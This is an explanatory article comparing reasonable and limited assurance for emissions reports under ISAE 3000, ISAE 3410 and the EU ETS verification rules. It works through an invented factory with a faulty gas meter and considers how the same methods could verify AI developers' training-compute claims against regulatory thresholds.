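# Reasonable and limited assurance for emissions reports and AI training compute claims

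## The two levels of assurance and what a compute claim is

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner tests a reported statement against set rules and gives a conclusion for the people who will rely on it. The audit of a company's accounts is a familiar example, but the method also works for non-financial figures, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many corporate carbon reports follow GHG Protocol's accounting rules, and its *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) recommends third-party assurance for every company and notes that some regulations and emissions programmes may require it. A practitioner can provide reasonable assurance, which is the higher level, or limited assurance, which is the lower. An outsider could also test an AI developer's figure for training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model, at either level.

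The definitions come from two international standards and an EU regulation. The general standard is ISAE 3000 (Revised), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote and national bodies reissue. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) is one such edition. ISAE 3410 adds rules for greenhouse gas statements, and AUASB's *Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2025) is its Australian edition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) covers assurance under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), in which large emitters must surrender an allowance for each tonne they report.

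A new standard for assuring sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025). It will replace ISAE 3000 in that field, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*, and the AUASB edition of ISAE 3410 stops applying to periods that start after 14 December 2026. A carbon report for calendar year 2026 would therefore normally still fall under ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3410. A compute figure is not sustainability information in any ordinary sense, so ISAE 3000 looks like the standard that would govern it. Its list of possible subjects includes a statement that someone has complied with a law.

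### Who takes part, and what they work with

The reporter makes the statement and is responsible for it, the verifier tests it, and the user relies on it to make a decision. ISO's *Greenhouse gases* (2019), the verification part of the ISO 14064 series, calls the reporter the "responsible party" and defines the verifier as "competent and impartial". It lists regulators, financiers and local communities among the possible users. ISO calls whoever requests the work the client, and when the client is the reporter, the reporter chooses its own verifier. To limit this conflict of interest, the European Commission regulation requires the verifier to act in the public interest and stay independent of both the operator and the authorities that run the scheme. Under ISAE 3000, the users or even a legislature can commission the engagement, and this option is also available for compute figures.

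Usually the reporter does the measuring and the verifier checks the result. Accountants call this an attestation engagement, and it is the only kind ISAE 3410 covers. In a direct engagement, the verifier does the measuring. For an AI developer, the verifier would calculate the compute figure from the developer's records, rather than check a figure the developer had calculated.

The criteria are the rules for calculating the figure, and the verifier tests the figure against them. Different rules give different answers for the same facts. ISAE 3000 illustrates this with customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. For emissions, the New Zealand edition of ISAE 3410, XRB's *Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012), requires the criteria to cover at least how to draw the organisation's boundary, which gases count,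 which calculation methods are acceptable, and what the reporter must disclose about its own judgements. A compute figure needs close equivalents, such as rules on which training runs count and which estimation method the developer may use. Criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable-assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition makes explicit, so a verifier cannot make up for a vague counting rule by offering only limited assurance.

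Evidence is the information the verifier uses to reach a conclusion. There has to be enough of it (sufficiency), and it has to be good enough (appropriateness). The AUASB text lists the same methods for both levels: inspecting documents, observing a process, getting outside confirmation, redoing a calculation, re-performing a procedure, comparing the data with expected values, and asking staff. The levels differ in which methods the verifier relies on and how extensively the verifier uses them.

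A misstatement is a gap between the reported figure and the figure that the criteria would have produced. It can be deliberate or accidental, and omissions count. The European Commission's definition for the EU ETS excludes uncertainty that its monitoring rules permit, which matters a good deal for compute. If a fuel meter's readings vary within the allowed tolerance, there is no misstatement, even though the reported total differs from the true one.

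Materiality is the size at which a misstatement would matter to users. Under the same regulation a misstatement is material if, alone or added to others, it exceeds a numerical materiality level, or if it could affect how the authority treats the report. So a small error can still be material because of what it changes. Small errors also add up, and verifiers allow for this by planning their tests around a lower figure, which the XRB text calls performance materiality. If 5,000 tonnes would matter, a verifier might test as though 3,500 did, to leave room for errors that nobody found or corrected. (The tonnages are invented.)

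### The two levels

ISAE 3000 defines both levels of assurance in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the verifier gives an inappropriate conclusion on a figure that contains a material misstatement. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the verifier reduces that risk to "an acceptably low level" in the circumstances and states an opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the verifier accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

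The conclusions read differently as a result. Reduced to a sentence each, and put in terms of an emissions statement, they are:

- Reasonable assurance, positive form: "In our opinion, the statement complies with the criteria in all material respects."
- Limited assurance, negative form: "Nothing we found leads us to believe that the statement contains a material misstatement."

The labels "positive" and "negative" come from an older vocabulary. The *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) defined reasonable assurance through its "positive form of expression". The EU ETS regulation still defines it similarly, as "a high but not absolute level of assurance, expressed positively", and requires every verifier to aim for that level. Limited assurance is weaker than it sounds to many readers, because a verifier who checked little can truthfully report having found nothing wrong.

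Limited assurance must still be "meaningful", so the verifier must plan to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". ISAE 3000 allows limited assurance to range from just above this minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited conclusions with identical wording can rest on very different amounts of work. The level needed within this range depends partly on the consequences for users of a wrong conclusion. The worse those consequences, the more assurance users need for it to be meaningful, and in some cases only a reasonable assurance engagement is enough.

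The client and the verifier set the level of assurance when they agree the terms. After that, the verifier may not accept a change without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence it has already obtained. If a reporter asks to drop from reasonable to limited assurance because the tests are going badly, the verifier will probably refuse.

### The audit risk model

ISAE 3000 breaks engagement risk into components. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of the figure to material misstatement before anyone considers the reporter's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent the misstatement, or to find and correct it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the verifier's own tests then miss it. The verifier directly influences only detection risk. The European Commission uses the same components under the name "verification risk" and describes the whole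 as a function of the parts. Neither text writes the function out. The usual textbook version is a product:

overall risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose that inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5. Before verification, the chance that the figure contains a material misstatement is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A verifier who accepts an overall risk of 5% can tolerate a detection risk of 0.05 / 0.4, or 12.5%, while one who accepts 20% can tolerate 0.20 / 0.4, or 50%. All these values are illustrative.

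We can apply the same numbers to 100 similar engagements, in 40 of which the figure contains a material misstatement. For simplicity, we assume that the verifier never raises a false alarm and that every reporter whose misstatement the verifier finds gets an unfavourable conclusion.

| Accepted overall risk | Allowed detection risk | Misstated figures caught, of 40 | Clean conclusions | Clean conclusions that are wrong |
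|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 35 | 65 | 5 (about 8%) |
| 20% | 50% | 20 | 80 | 20 (25%) |

The last column gives the share of clean conclusions that are wrong, which is what a user holding a clean conclusion wants to know. This share is higher than the accepted overall risk in both rows. The 5% is a share of all engagements, whereas 5 in 65 clean conclusions are wrong.

The model also shows why weak controls mean more testing for the verifier. If the reporter has no controls worth relying on, control risk is 1, and the verifier must keep detection risk no higher than 6.25% to meet the same 5% target. According to ISAE 3000, verifiers in limited engagements often gather evidence without testing controls, and control risk then plays a smaller part in the planning.

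The definitions of reasonable assurance do not set a probability such as 95%. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and considering risk is a matter of professional judgement, not precise measurement. The EU ETS definition describes the level only as "high but not absolute", and the objectives in ISAE 3410 give no probability for either level. Percentages in verification rules are usually materiality levels, which refer to the size of an error. The product formula is best used for reasoning about where effort should go.

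### What the level does not describe

The level of assurance describes the verifier's work, not the quality of the reported figure. The recitals of the EU ETS regulation, in which the European Commission gives its reasons, tie the level to the depth and detail of the verification and to the wording of the opinion. A carefully kept carbon inventory may receive only a limited conclusion because its owner bought nothing more, and a figure with a wide error margin can receive a clean opinion at reasonable assurance if the reporter followed criteria that allow such a margin. The second case is more likely to cause trouble for compute claims. If the rules let a developer estimate its compute with a simple formula, a verifier can be fully satisfied that the developer applied the formula correctly even when the actual number of operations differs noticeably from the estimate.

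Neither level is a guarantee. According to ISAE 3000, even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because verifiers test selectively, controls have inherent limits, much of the available evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, and verifiers rely on judgement throughout. Removing the remaining risk would rarely be possible or worth the money.

### Agreed-upon procedures

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client, sometimes with other parties, settles in advance exactly what the practitioner will do, and the practitioner does it and reports the findings. This kind of engagement looks like assurance but isn't, because the practitioner gives no conclusion about the figure as a whole. Under ISO's rules, the users are responsible for interpreting the findings.

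In an agreed-upon procedures engagement on a compute figure, the verifier might compare the chip-hours in a developer's scheduling logs with its cloud invoices for three named months. The verifier would report that the two records matched in two months and differed by 4% in the third, but not whether the total is right or whether anyone left out a training run. An assurance engagement at either level has to address those questions, so the verifier decides which procedures are necessary, whatever the client prefers, and may have to add more when something unexpected turns up. Agreed-upon procedures can still suit a user with one narrow question and the expertise to interpret the answer, but they cannot support a statement that somebody has assured the figure.

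ISO also distinguishes verification, which deals with historical data, from validation, which examines the assumptions behind a projection. A developer's forecast of the compute that a planned training run will use falls under validation. Once the run has finished, a verifier can check the developer's count of the compute it used.

### Compute claims and thresholds

People measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 as a threshold and California's law on frontier models uses 10^26, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on additional duties. A compute claim is a developer's statement of how much compute it used to train a model, or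 only that the amount is above or below such a threshold. The developer holds most of the records behind the claim (chip counts, running times, and logs of abandoned and repeated runs), so its own calculation initially determines which duties apply. If a developer reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP when a correct count under the rules would give 1.01 × 10^25, the error is about 5%. An error of that size might be considered minor in many carbon reports, but here it wrongly places the model below the European threshold.

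## How a reasonable-assurance verification is done under the EU ETS

An industrial site in the EU ETS reports its emissions once a year. An accredited verifier checks the report before the operator (the company that runs the site) submits it to the competent authority (the public body that administers the scheme). The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2018/2067, whose current version dates from June 2025, sets the rules for the whole engagement, from deciding whether to accept a client to choosing an opinion. We follow an invented factory through the steps. It burns natural gas and reports 200,000 tonnes of CO2 for the year.

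### Why emissions trading requires the higher level

In the recitals, the European Commission takes the requirement for reasonable assurance from the verification principles in the EU ETS directive and gives no further argument for it. The likely reason is that the allowances an operator must surrender have a market price, so it can save money by under-reporting its emissions. According to the Czech market bulletin *Zprávy o trhu EU ETS* (Průmyslová ekologie, 2026), an allowance for delivery in December 2026 cost about €77.75 on 15 June 2026. At that price, allowances for the factory's 200,000 tonnes cost €15.55 million, and the operator saves €77.75 for every tonne it leaves out of its report. Free allowances do not remove this incentive, because an operator can sell any that it does not have to surrender.

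The operator also keeps the meters and the records, so the authority depends on a third party to find omissions. An unreported tonne weakens the scheme because the cap works by limiting the number of allowances, and that tonne is emitted without one.

Reasonable assurance is easier to reach here than under loose counting rules, because the operator and the authority settle the method in advance. The operator writes a monitoring plan that sets out which fuels and processes count, which instruments measure them, which factors convert fuel into CO2, and how to fill gaps in the data. The authority approves the plan, and the verifier then checks whether the operator followed it. The verifier must also report any breach of the EU's monitoring rules, even if the authority has approved the plan.

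### How large an error matters

Article 23 of the regulation sets the materiality level at 5% of total reported emissions for sites in categories A and B, and at 2% for category C, the largest sites. The monitoring regulation, 2018/2066, sets the boundary between B and C at 500,000 tonnes a year. The factory is therefore in category B, and its materiality level is 10,000 tonnes.

At the June price, 10,000 tonnes are worth €777,500. Brannvoll quoted the same December contract at €88 in January 2026 (*CBAM enters into force*) and at €71 in March (*Carbon market supported by higher energy complex but volatility expected*). Over that range, the factory's materiality level stays at 10,000 tonnes but its value varies between €710,000 and €880,000.

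The lower percentage for large sites keeps the permitted error from growing in proportion to emissions. A site that reports 600,000 tonnes has a materiality level of 12,000 tonnes, only slightly more than the factory's. The Commission thus uses materiality to adjust the strictness of the check to the size of the site, and keeps the level of assurance the same for all sites.

### Before the contract

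Before signing a contract, the verifier reviews information from the operator, evaluates the risks of taking on the job, and checks that its accreditation covers the activity and that it has people who understand the site. Then it estimates the time it needs. Under Article 9, the estimate must take into account the complexity of the site, the detail of the monitoring plan, the materiality level, the state of the operator's data systems and controls, and the location of the data. The factory, with one fuel and two meters, will need far less time than a refinery with dozens of fuels and processes.

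The regulation requires the contract to let the verifier charge for additional time if the data systems turn out to be more complex than expected, or if the verifier finds errors or insufficient data. This protects the quality of the work, because a verifier on a strictly fixed fee would lose money on every problem it pursued.

### Strategic analysis and risk analysis

Once the engagement begins, the operator gives the verifier its permit, the approved monitoring plan with a record of any changes, a description of how data move from the meters to the report, its own risk assessment, its written procedures, its correspondence with the authority, and evidence that its instruments are within the permitted uncertainty. If a different firm did the previous year's verification, the operator also provides that firm's report.

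The verifier uses these documents to carry out the strategic analysis, which establishes what kind of site this is and how large the task will be. The verifier looks at the emission sources, the measuring equipment, the origin of the calculation factors and management's general attitude to controls. It also checks that it has the latest approved version of the plan. If the factory had installed another boiler in May and the plan didn't mention it, the verifier would ask whether the operator had notified the authority and whether the total included the boiler's gas. The verifier also uses the analysis to check the contract, by confirming that the team is competent and has enough time.

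In the risk analysis, the verifier works out where a material misstatement could arise. It applies the audit risk model's concepts of inherent risk and control risk to the individual quantities behind the total. At the factory, the main gas meter carries a high inherent risk because most of the reported emissions depend on it. A standard emission factor that the operator copies from an official list carries less. The verifier then looks at what the operator does about each risk and how likely those measures are to fail. If the operator's own risk assessment overlooks a relevant risk, the verifier must tell the operator.

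Both analyses can change during the verification. The verifier has to revise the risk analysis when new information makes this necessary, and then change or repeat its tests. A verifier who finds less risk than expected can reduce the work.

### The verification plan and the size of samples

The verifier turns the risk analysis into a verification plan with three parts: a programme that sets out what the verifier will do and when, a test plan for the operator's controls, and a sampling plan for the data. The verifier may use samples only where the risk analysis justifies them. The factory has only 24 monthly meter totals for the year, so the verifier could check them all. Sampling is more useful for the thousands of hourly readings behind those totals, or for a site with hundreds of fuel deliveries.

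The regulation lists the factors that determine the size of a data sample, but gives no formula. They are the inherent and control risks, the results of the analytical procedures, the materiality level, the share of the total that a data element contributes, and the requirement to reach reasonable assurance. A simple calculation shows how the first of these can affect the number. Suppose that 5% of the fuel delivery records at a site contain an error, and that errors at this rate would add up to a material misstatement. The verifier picks n records at random from a large set and recognises every error it sees. The chance that it sees none is:

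chance of missing the problem = 0.95ⁿ

In the earlier example of the audit risk model, the verifier could accept a detection risk of 12.5% when the operator's controls worked half the time, which requires a sample of 41 records. When the verifier could not rely on the controls at all, the acceptable detection risk fell to 6.25%, which requires 55 records. A real verifier would also consider the size of each delivery, since an error in a large one matters more.

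The formula works only for errors that are scattered among the records and visible in them. A faulty meter can make every reading wrong by the same proportion. No single reading then looks wrong, so taking more samples from the same log will not reveal the error.

### Tests of controls

Controls are the operator's measures against error, such as a calibration schedule for the meters, a second person who reviews the calculations, or limits on who can edit the database. Article 14 requires the verifier to check that these measures are documented, that staff carry them out and maintain them, and that they reduce the risk of error. A written procedure isn't enough evidence that a control reduces the risk, so if the factory's procedure calls for a monthly review of the gas data, the verifier might ask for the signed reviews from several months and check whether the reviewer followed up on unusual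 values.

The verifier also traces the data from the first measurement to the final report, including through the IT systems in between. At the factory, the data passes from the meter to the plant's control system, then to a spreadsheet, and finally to the reported figure. At each transfer, someone could leave out a month of data, mix up units or overwrite a value.

If a control fails its test, the verifier needs more evidence from the data. The verifier can do less data testing when controls are good, but can never skip it. In an ordinary verification, the regulation requires three kinds of substantive testing (tests of the figures themselves): analytical procedures, detailed data checks, and a check on the monitoring method.

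### Tests of the data

Analytical procedures test whether the figures are plausible, and the verifier uses them at three stages. Early on, it looks at the aggregated data to understand them and see where problems might be. During the main work, it looks for outliers and structural errors in the total and the underlying data. At the end, it checks the totals again to make sure the operator has resolved every error correctly. If the factory's gas use fell by 10% while production stayed level, the verifier would have to ask why, and Article 15 requires additional evidence to support the explanation. If the operator said new boilers caused the fall, for example, there should be a purchase order and a commissioning report.

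In detailed data checks, the verifier traces reported figures back to the primary source, compares them with outside sources such as supplier invoices, reconciles different sets of records, and redoes calculations. The verifier also checks the site's boundaries and whether the list of emission sources is complete. An omitted source has no reported figure to trace, so for these two checks the verifier has to search site drawings, equipment lists and purchase records, or the site itself.

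In the third kind of test, the verifier checks that the operator applied the approved method, using the meter named in the plan, the right emission factor and the right sampling schedule for fuel analysis. Where the monitoring rules limit uncertainty, the operator has to show that its meter is within the limit, and the verifier must also confirm that the information behind the operator's uncertainty calculation is valid.

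The verifier checks gaps in the data separately. If the factory's meter was out of service for three days, the verifier checks whether the operator filled the gap with the method in the plan and whether that method was appropriate. If the plan has no suitable method and the operator can't get approval for another in time, the verifier checks that the estimate does not understate emissions. It must also check the controls meant to prevent the gap.

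### The site visit

The verifier visits the site at least once during the verification to inspect the instruments, interview staff, and compare the site with the boundaries and emission sources in the plan. The rules allow a waiver for certain simple or remote sites. The verifier also decides whether to visit other locations. If staff at the company's headquarters compile the factory's report, the verifier may need to see how they do it.

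Interviews can produce evidence that the documents don't contain. For example, a technician may remember repairing a meter even if the person who prepares the report doesn't know about the repair.

### Finding a faulty gas meter

Suppose the factory has two gas meters. The main one measures gas going to the boilers and accounts for 144,000 of the reported tonnes. The other measures gas going to a furnace and accounts for 56,000. Just before the year began, a technician replaced the pressure sensor on the main meter and entered the wrong setting. The meter has recorded 10% too little gas ever since, which we assume is well outside the uncertainty the monitoring plan permits.

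The boilers' true emissions were 160,000 tonnes, so the report is 16,000 tonnes too low. The error is 8% of the reported total and above the materiality level of 10,000 tonnes. At the June price the operator would save €1.24 million, possibly without anyone at the factory knowing.

| Test | What the verifier would learn |
|---|---|
| Redo the calculation from the meter readings | Nothing, because the arithmetic is correct |
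| Trace the reported total back to the meter's log | Nothing, because the log contains the wrong readings |
| Compare gas use per tonne of product with earlier years | A fall of 10% that needs an explanation |
| Compare the readings with the supplier's invoices | A gap of 10%, if the supplier has its own meter |
| Review maintenance and calibration records | A new sensor with no calibration afterwards |
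| Inspect the meter and interview the technician | The wrong setting, if the verifier compares it with the sensor's specifications |

The first two tests are standard, and the verifier must still do them because they would find a copying mistake or a missing month. They can't find this fault because they compare the meter with itself. The other four use evidence other than this year's meter readings, but they can also fail. If the supplier bills the factory from the same meter, the invoices contain the same error. If the setting had been wrong for five years and the verifier compared only the last three, gas use would look stable.

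To take invented percentages, suppose the comparison with earlier years has a 60% chance of exposing the fault, the invoices 80%, and the calibration records 50%. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4%, well within the 12.5% from the earlier example. But if the supplier uses the same meter, the invoices can't expose the fault, and the chance of missing it rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. That is too high, so the verifier needs another independent source of evidence. It could ask for a fresh calibration, or estimate the gas use from the amount of steam the boilers produced. Real tests are rarely independent, especially if someone is hiding the fault and has altered several records to match.

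### Correcting errors

When the verifier finds a misstatement or a non-conformity (a departure from the permit or the approved monitoring plan), it promptly tells the operator and asks for a correction. The operator must correct both, however small, so the factory must fix even misstatements below its materiality level of 10,000 tonnes. The materiality level guides how closely the verifier looks and determines how any remaining error affects the opinion.

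If the verifier finds the error in a sample, it also asks what caused it. It then decides whether to enlarge the sample, run other tests, or have the operator correct a whole section of the data. With the faulty meter, the verifier would want to know whether the same technician had also worked on the furnace meter. A single typing error in an invoice would need much less follow-up.

Most operators will presumably correct the report, because an unfavourable opinion goes to the authority. The factory would restate its emissions as 216,000 tonnes and surrender 16,000 more allowances. The verifier also checks the new figure and reviews the operator's reasons for every difference between the earlier and final data.

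If the operator refuses to correct an error, the verifier asks for the main causes and judges whether the remaining errors are material, individually or together. A shortfall of 16,000 tonnes is clearly material. If the fault had begun in July, the shortfall would have been about 8,000 tonnes, which is below the materiality level. The verifier could still treat it as material if its size, nature and circumstances justify this. An error that the plant manager knew about and left in place might well qualify. The verifier also includes uncorrected immaterial errors in the verification report, stating their size and why they were considered immaterial.

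### Independent review and the opinion

Before the verifier issues its report, an independent reviewer who did none of the work under review examines the draft report and the verification file. The reviewer must be as competent as the lead auditor, and checks that the team followed the regulation and used proper professional care, and that the evidence is sufficient for reasonable assurance. If the verification report changes after this review, the reviewer also checks the changes. The file must be clear enough for the national accreditation body to judge the work, and the competent authority can ask to see it.

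The verifier then chooses among four opinions.

| Opinion | When the verifier gives it | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Verified as satisfactory | The report is free from material misstatement | The operator corrected the total to 216,000 tonnes |
| Material misstatements | Material errors remain in the report | The operator kept the total at 200,000 tonnes |
| Scope too limited | The verifier could not get enough evidence | Four months of meter data are missing and nothing can replace them |
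| Non-conformities | Departures from the permit or plan make it too unclear whether the report is free from material misstatement | The operator used an unapproved method for part of the year, and the verifier can't tell what effect it had |

A verifier cannot fall back on limited assurance. If it can't gather enough evidence for a positive opinion, it must say so and cannot report instead that it found nothing wrong. It can give the third opinion if data are missing, if the authority has not approved the monitoring plan, if the plan is too vague to test the report against, or if the operator withheld information.

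Besides the opinion, the verification report lists the criteria, the dates of site visits and the people involved, and describes uncorrected errors and breaches of the monitoring rules. It may also include recommendations for improving the operator's controls or measurements. The next year, the verifier checks whether the operator acted on these recommendations and, if not, considers whether the risk of misstatement has increased.

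### Other EU regimes with the same level

The EU has since extended this model to several other reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* applies it to climate-neutrality reports, in which certain operators show whether they have met the milestones and targets in their climate-neutrality plans. The authority uses the result to decide whether to reduce an operator's free allowances. The verifier needs reasonable assurance that the report is free from material misstatement and that the operator has achieved its milestones and targets. For every operator, the materiality level is 5% of a quantity that depends on the type of target.

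Two additional opinions cover missed targets and insufficient evidence about the targets. The recitals allow a satisfactory opinion only if both conditions hold, but the operative article introduces them with "any of the following situations", so a verifier would be wise to require both.

The same amendment covers reports on the non-CO2 effects of aviation, also at reasonable assurance and with a materiality level of 5%. But if an approved IT system fills in the whole report without any input or changes from the airline, the report counts as verified. For airlines above the limits for small emitters, the verifier of the ordinary emissions report still checks that the flight information in the two reports is consistent.

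ETS2, the separate trading system for fuels used in buildings, road transport and some other sectors, has its own chapter in the regulation. Fuel suppliers submit the reports, and the verifier compares the fuel they released for consumption with the fuel they bought or received. Article 43b sets reasonable assurance as the aim, and the steps from strategic analysis to data checks closely follow those for industrial sites.

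The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) puts a charge on emissions from producing certain imported goods, such as cement and steel. The recitals to its verification rules, published on EUR-Lex, also call for an opinion with reasonable assurance. They state that materiality thresholds should balance the accuracy of the calculation against the complexity and novelty of the task. The National Law Review lists reasonable assurance among the requirements of Implementing Regulation 2025/2546 and says verifiers must normally visit the site in the first year and at least once every two years after that.

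According to a text from the Council of the EU, the CBAM rules should stay close to those of the EU ETS, for coherence and to reduce the administrative burden on verifiers and member states. Verification should also not favour goods made in the EU over imports. In March 2026 Brannvoll warned that a shortage of accredited verifiers could force importers to rely on default emission values, and that producers outside the EU could then face several times the correct charge.

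## How a limited-assurance engagement on a corporate carbon report is done

A corporate carbon report usually covers more than an EU ETS report. It adds up emissions from many sites, and often from suppliers and customers, using methods that no authority has approved in advance. Companies sort these emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers. Scope 2 comes from producing the energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers all other emissions that result from its activities, such as those from making the steel it buys.

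Under ISAE 3410, a company can obtain either limited or reasonable assurance on such a report. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012) reproduces the original international text. Where the two levels differ, it prints the requirements side by side, with an L for limited or an R for reasonable after the paragraph number. All other requirements apply to both levels. A verifier in a limited engagement may also carry out any R procedure if the circumstances call for it.

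Limited and reasonable assurance share many requirements. The verifier sets materiality, asks managers whether they know of any fraud, and judges whether the company's boundary and calculation methods suit its operations. It collects every misstatement that is not clearly trivial and asks the company to correct it. At the end, managers must confirm in writing that they have handed over all the relevant information. If the verifier seriously doubts the managers' integrity, it must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

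### Understanding the company and its controls

Before accepting the work, the verifier checks that the engagement covers enough of the company's emissions to be useful. If a company's factory emits 200,000 tonnes and its offices emit 3,000, users would learn very little from assurance on the offices alone, and the verifier would need a good reason to leave the factory out.

The verifier then has to learn how the company produces its figure. In a limited engagement it can learn about the controls by asking, and it must ask about the control environment (management's general attitude and competence), the information system, and the results of the company's own risk assessment. For example, it might ask the sustainability manager which people collect and review the gas data and which spreadsheet the data go into. It does not have to establish whether the review is well designed or whether anyone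 carries it out.

In a reasonable-assurance engagement, the verifier must also understand the relevant control activities and how the company monitors them. It has to evaluate their design and confirm that they are in place, which requires more than asking staff. If a control is a monthly review, for example, the verifier might look at a signed copy of one or watch someone do one.

A limited engagement sometimes needs control tests as well. If the data exist only in electronic form, for example, the verifier may have no other way to tell whether someone has altered them. If the answers suggest that the records are very poor, the verifier may conclude that it cannot complete the engagement.

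### Assessing risk

At both levels the verifier looks for risks that affect the whole report, such as untrained staff, and for risks in each material type of emission. In a reasonable engagement it divides the second kind further, into what accountants call assertions. For the gas that a factory burns, these come to five questions:

- Did the emissions occur, and do they belong to this company?
- Has the company recorded all of them?
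- Are the quantities accurate?
- Do they fall in the right year?
- Are they in the right category?

A verifier giving limited assurance may assess the gas as a single item. The verifier could reasonably rate that item as low risk because the company has reported gas for years and the calculation is simple. A verifier who asked separate questions about the item would be more likely to notice that the accuracy of the whole item depends on one meter.

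At either level of assurance, the verifier considers how likely it is that someone has misstated the figure on purpose, for instance because managers' bonuses depend on climate targets. It also considers whether the company has overlooked a less obvious source of emissions, such as leaking gas, and how much of the total is estimated. Where it sees a higher risk, it must obtain more persuasive evidence, even in a limited engagement.

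### Inquiry and analytical procedures

A limited-assurance verifier typically relies more on asking staff and on analytical procedures, and less on control tests and outside evidence, than a reasonable-assurance verifier does. In an ISAE 3410 example relevant to the faulty gas meter, a company measures its emissions with continuous equipment. A limited-assurance verifier may ask how often the company calibrates the equipment, while a reasonable-assurance verifier may examine the calibration records or test the calibration independently. For coal, a limited-assurance verifier may read the company's laboratory results, while a reasonable-assurance verifier may have the coal analysed.

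Analytical procedures also differ in precision. In a reasonable engagement the verifier's expectation must be precise enough to reveal a material misstatement. In a limited one it often concerns only the direction of a trend. Suppose a delivery fleet emitted 40,000 tonnes last year and drove 5% further this year with the same vehicles. A precise expectation would be 42,000 tonnes. If the company reports 40,500, the figure has risen, as it should, and a limited verifier might accept it. The reasonable verifier sees a gap of 1,500 tonnes and, if 1,000 would be material, has to investigate. (The figures are invented.)

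In a limited-assurance engagement, the verifier can also use coarser data, such as regional totals instead of site totals, and do less to check that the data are reliable. When a result looks odd, the verifier must ask the company about it and then consider whether the answer makes other procedures necessary. In a reasonable-assurance engagement, the verifier must always obtain evidence to support the answer. I think this is the most important difference between the two levels, because a verifier giving limited assurance can accept a sincere but mistaken explanation without further evidence.

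ISAE 3410 allows precise tests in a limited-assurance engagement where physics or chemistry fixes the relationship between two quantities, such as fuel burned and CO2 released. A test based on fuel burned can be no more accurate than the fuel figure it uses.

### Samples and site visits

Limited engagements also tend to use smaller samples. In the earlier sampling example, a verifier who accepted a 12.5% chance of missing the problem needed 41 records, while one who accepted a 50% chance would need only 14.

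Verifiers use their judgement about site visits at both levels of assurance. They often visit every significant site with Scope 1 emissions when giving reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they usually visit fewer, but if a company has several such sites, they may need to see some of them to reach a meaningful level of assurance. Visits are especially useful in the first year, when the verifier doesn't yet know whether the list of sources is complete. Where a visit isn't practical, the verifier can review energy flow diagrams, send the site's managers a questionnaire or look at satellite images.

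### Estimates and the final total

Much of a corporate report consists of estimates, particularly in Scope 3. Suppose a company spends €50 million a year on steel parts. It multiplies this by a published factor of 1.2 kg of CO2 per euro and reports 60,000 tonnes. Another database gives a factor of 0.9 kg, which would make it 45,000 tonnes. (These factors are also invented.)

At both levels the verifier checks that the method follows the criteria, suits the purpose and has not changed without good reason. A limited verifier then considers whether it needs to do anything else. A reasonable verifier who has identified a risk in the estimate must do at least one of the following:

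- test the data and assumptions behind it
- test the controls over how the company made it, together with other suitable procedures
- work out its own figure or range and compare

If it chooses a range, it must narrow the range until every value in it is reasonable. For the steel parts, this could mean finding out which factor better matches the suppliers' production methods, information the company may not have.

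The verifier also checks how the company combined the data. In both kinds of engagement, the verifier must reconcile the report with the underlying records. But if the company removed 6,000 tonnes because it had sold a warehouse, the verifier can just ask about the adjustment under limited assurance, but has to examine it under reasonable assurance, for example by reading the sale contract.

### When the verifier must dig further

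Even in a limited-assurance engagement, paragraph 49L requires the verifier to carry out additional procedures if it learns of something that makes it believe the report may be materially misstated. It must continue until it can conclude either that the matter is unlikely to cause a material misstatement or that it does cause one.

On a site visit, for example, the verifier might notice a generator missing from the list of emission sources. It would first ask whether the company had included the generator elsewhere. If the answer was unclear, it might check fuel deliveries and running hours. The verifier uses its judgement to decide how much more to do, but it needs stronger evidence when a material misstatement is more likely. If it cannot settle the question, there is a scope limitation, and it cannot give a clean conclusion.

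The duty applies only to the suspicious item, so the verifier may test the generator as thoroughly as it would in a reasonable-assurance engagement while its evidence on everything else stays limited. The threshold for further work is also higher than in a reasonable-assurance engagement, where the verifier must revise its risk assessment and its tests whenever new evidence is inconsistent with that assessment. A verifier in a limited-assurance engagement also runs fewer tests, so it has fewer chances to find a warning sign.

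### What only reasonable assurance requires

The table lists the main requirements that ISAE 3410 applies only to reasonable engagements, next to their limited counterparts.

| Part of the work | Required only for reasonable assurance | Requirement for limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding controls | Understand the relevant control activities and how the company monitors them | Ask about the control environment, the information system and the results of the company's risk assessment |
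| Design of controls | Evaluate the design and confirm, by more than asking, that the controls are in place | None |
| Risk assessment | Assess each material type of emission assertion by assertion | Assess each material type as a whole |
| Tests of controls | Test controls if the verifier relies on them, or if other tests cannot provide enough evidence | None |
| Tests of the data | Perform detailed tests or analytical procedures on every material type, however low the risk | Respond to the risks identified |
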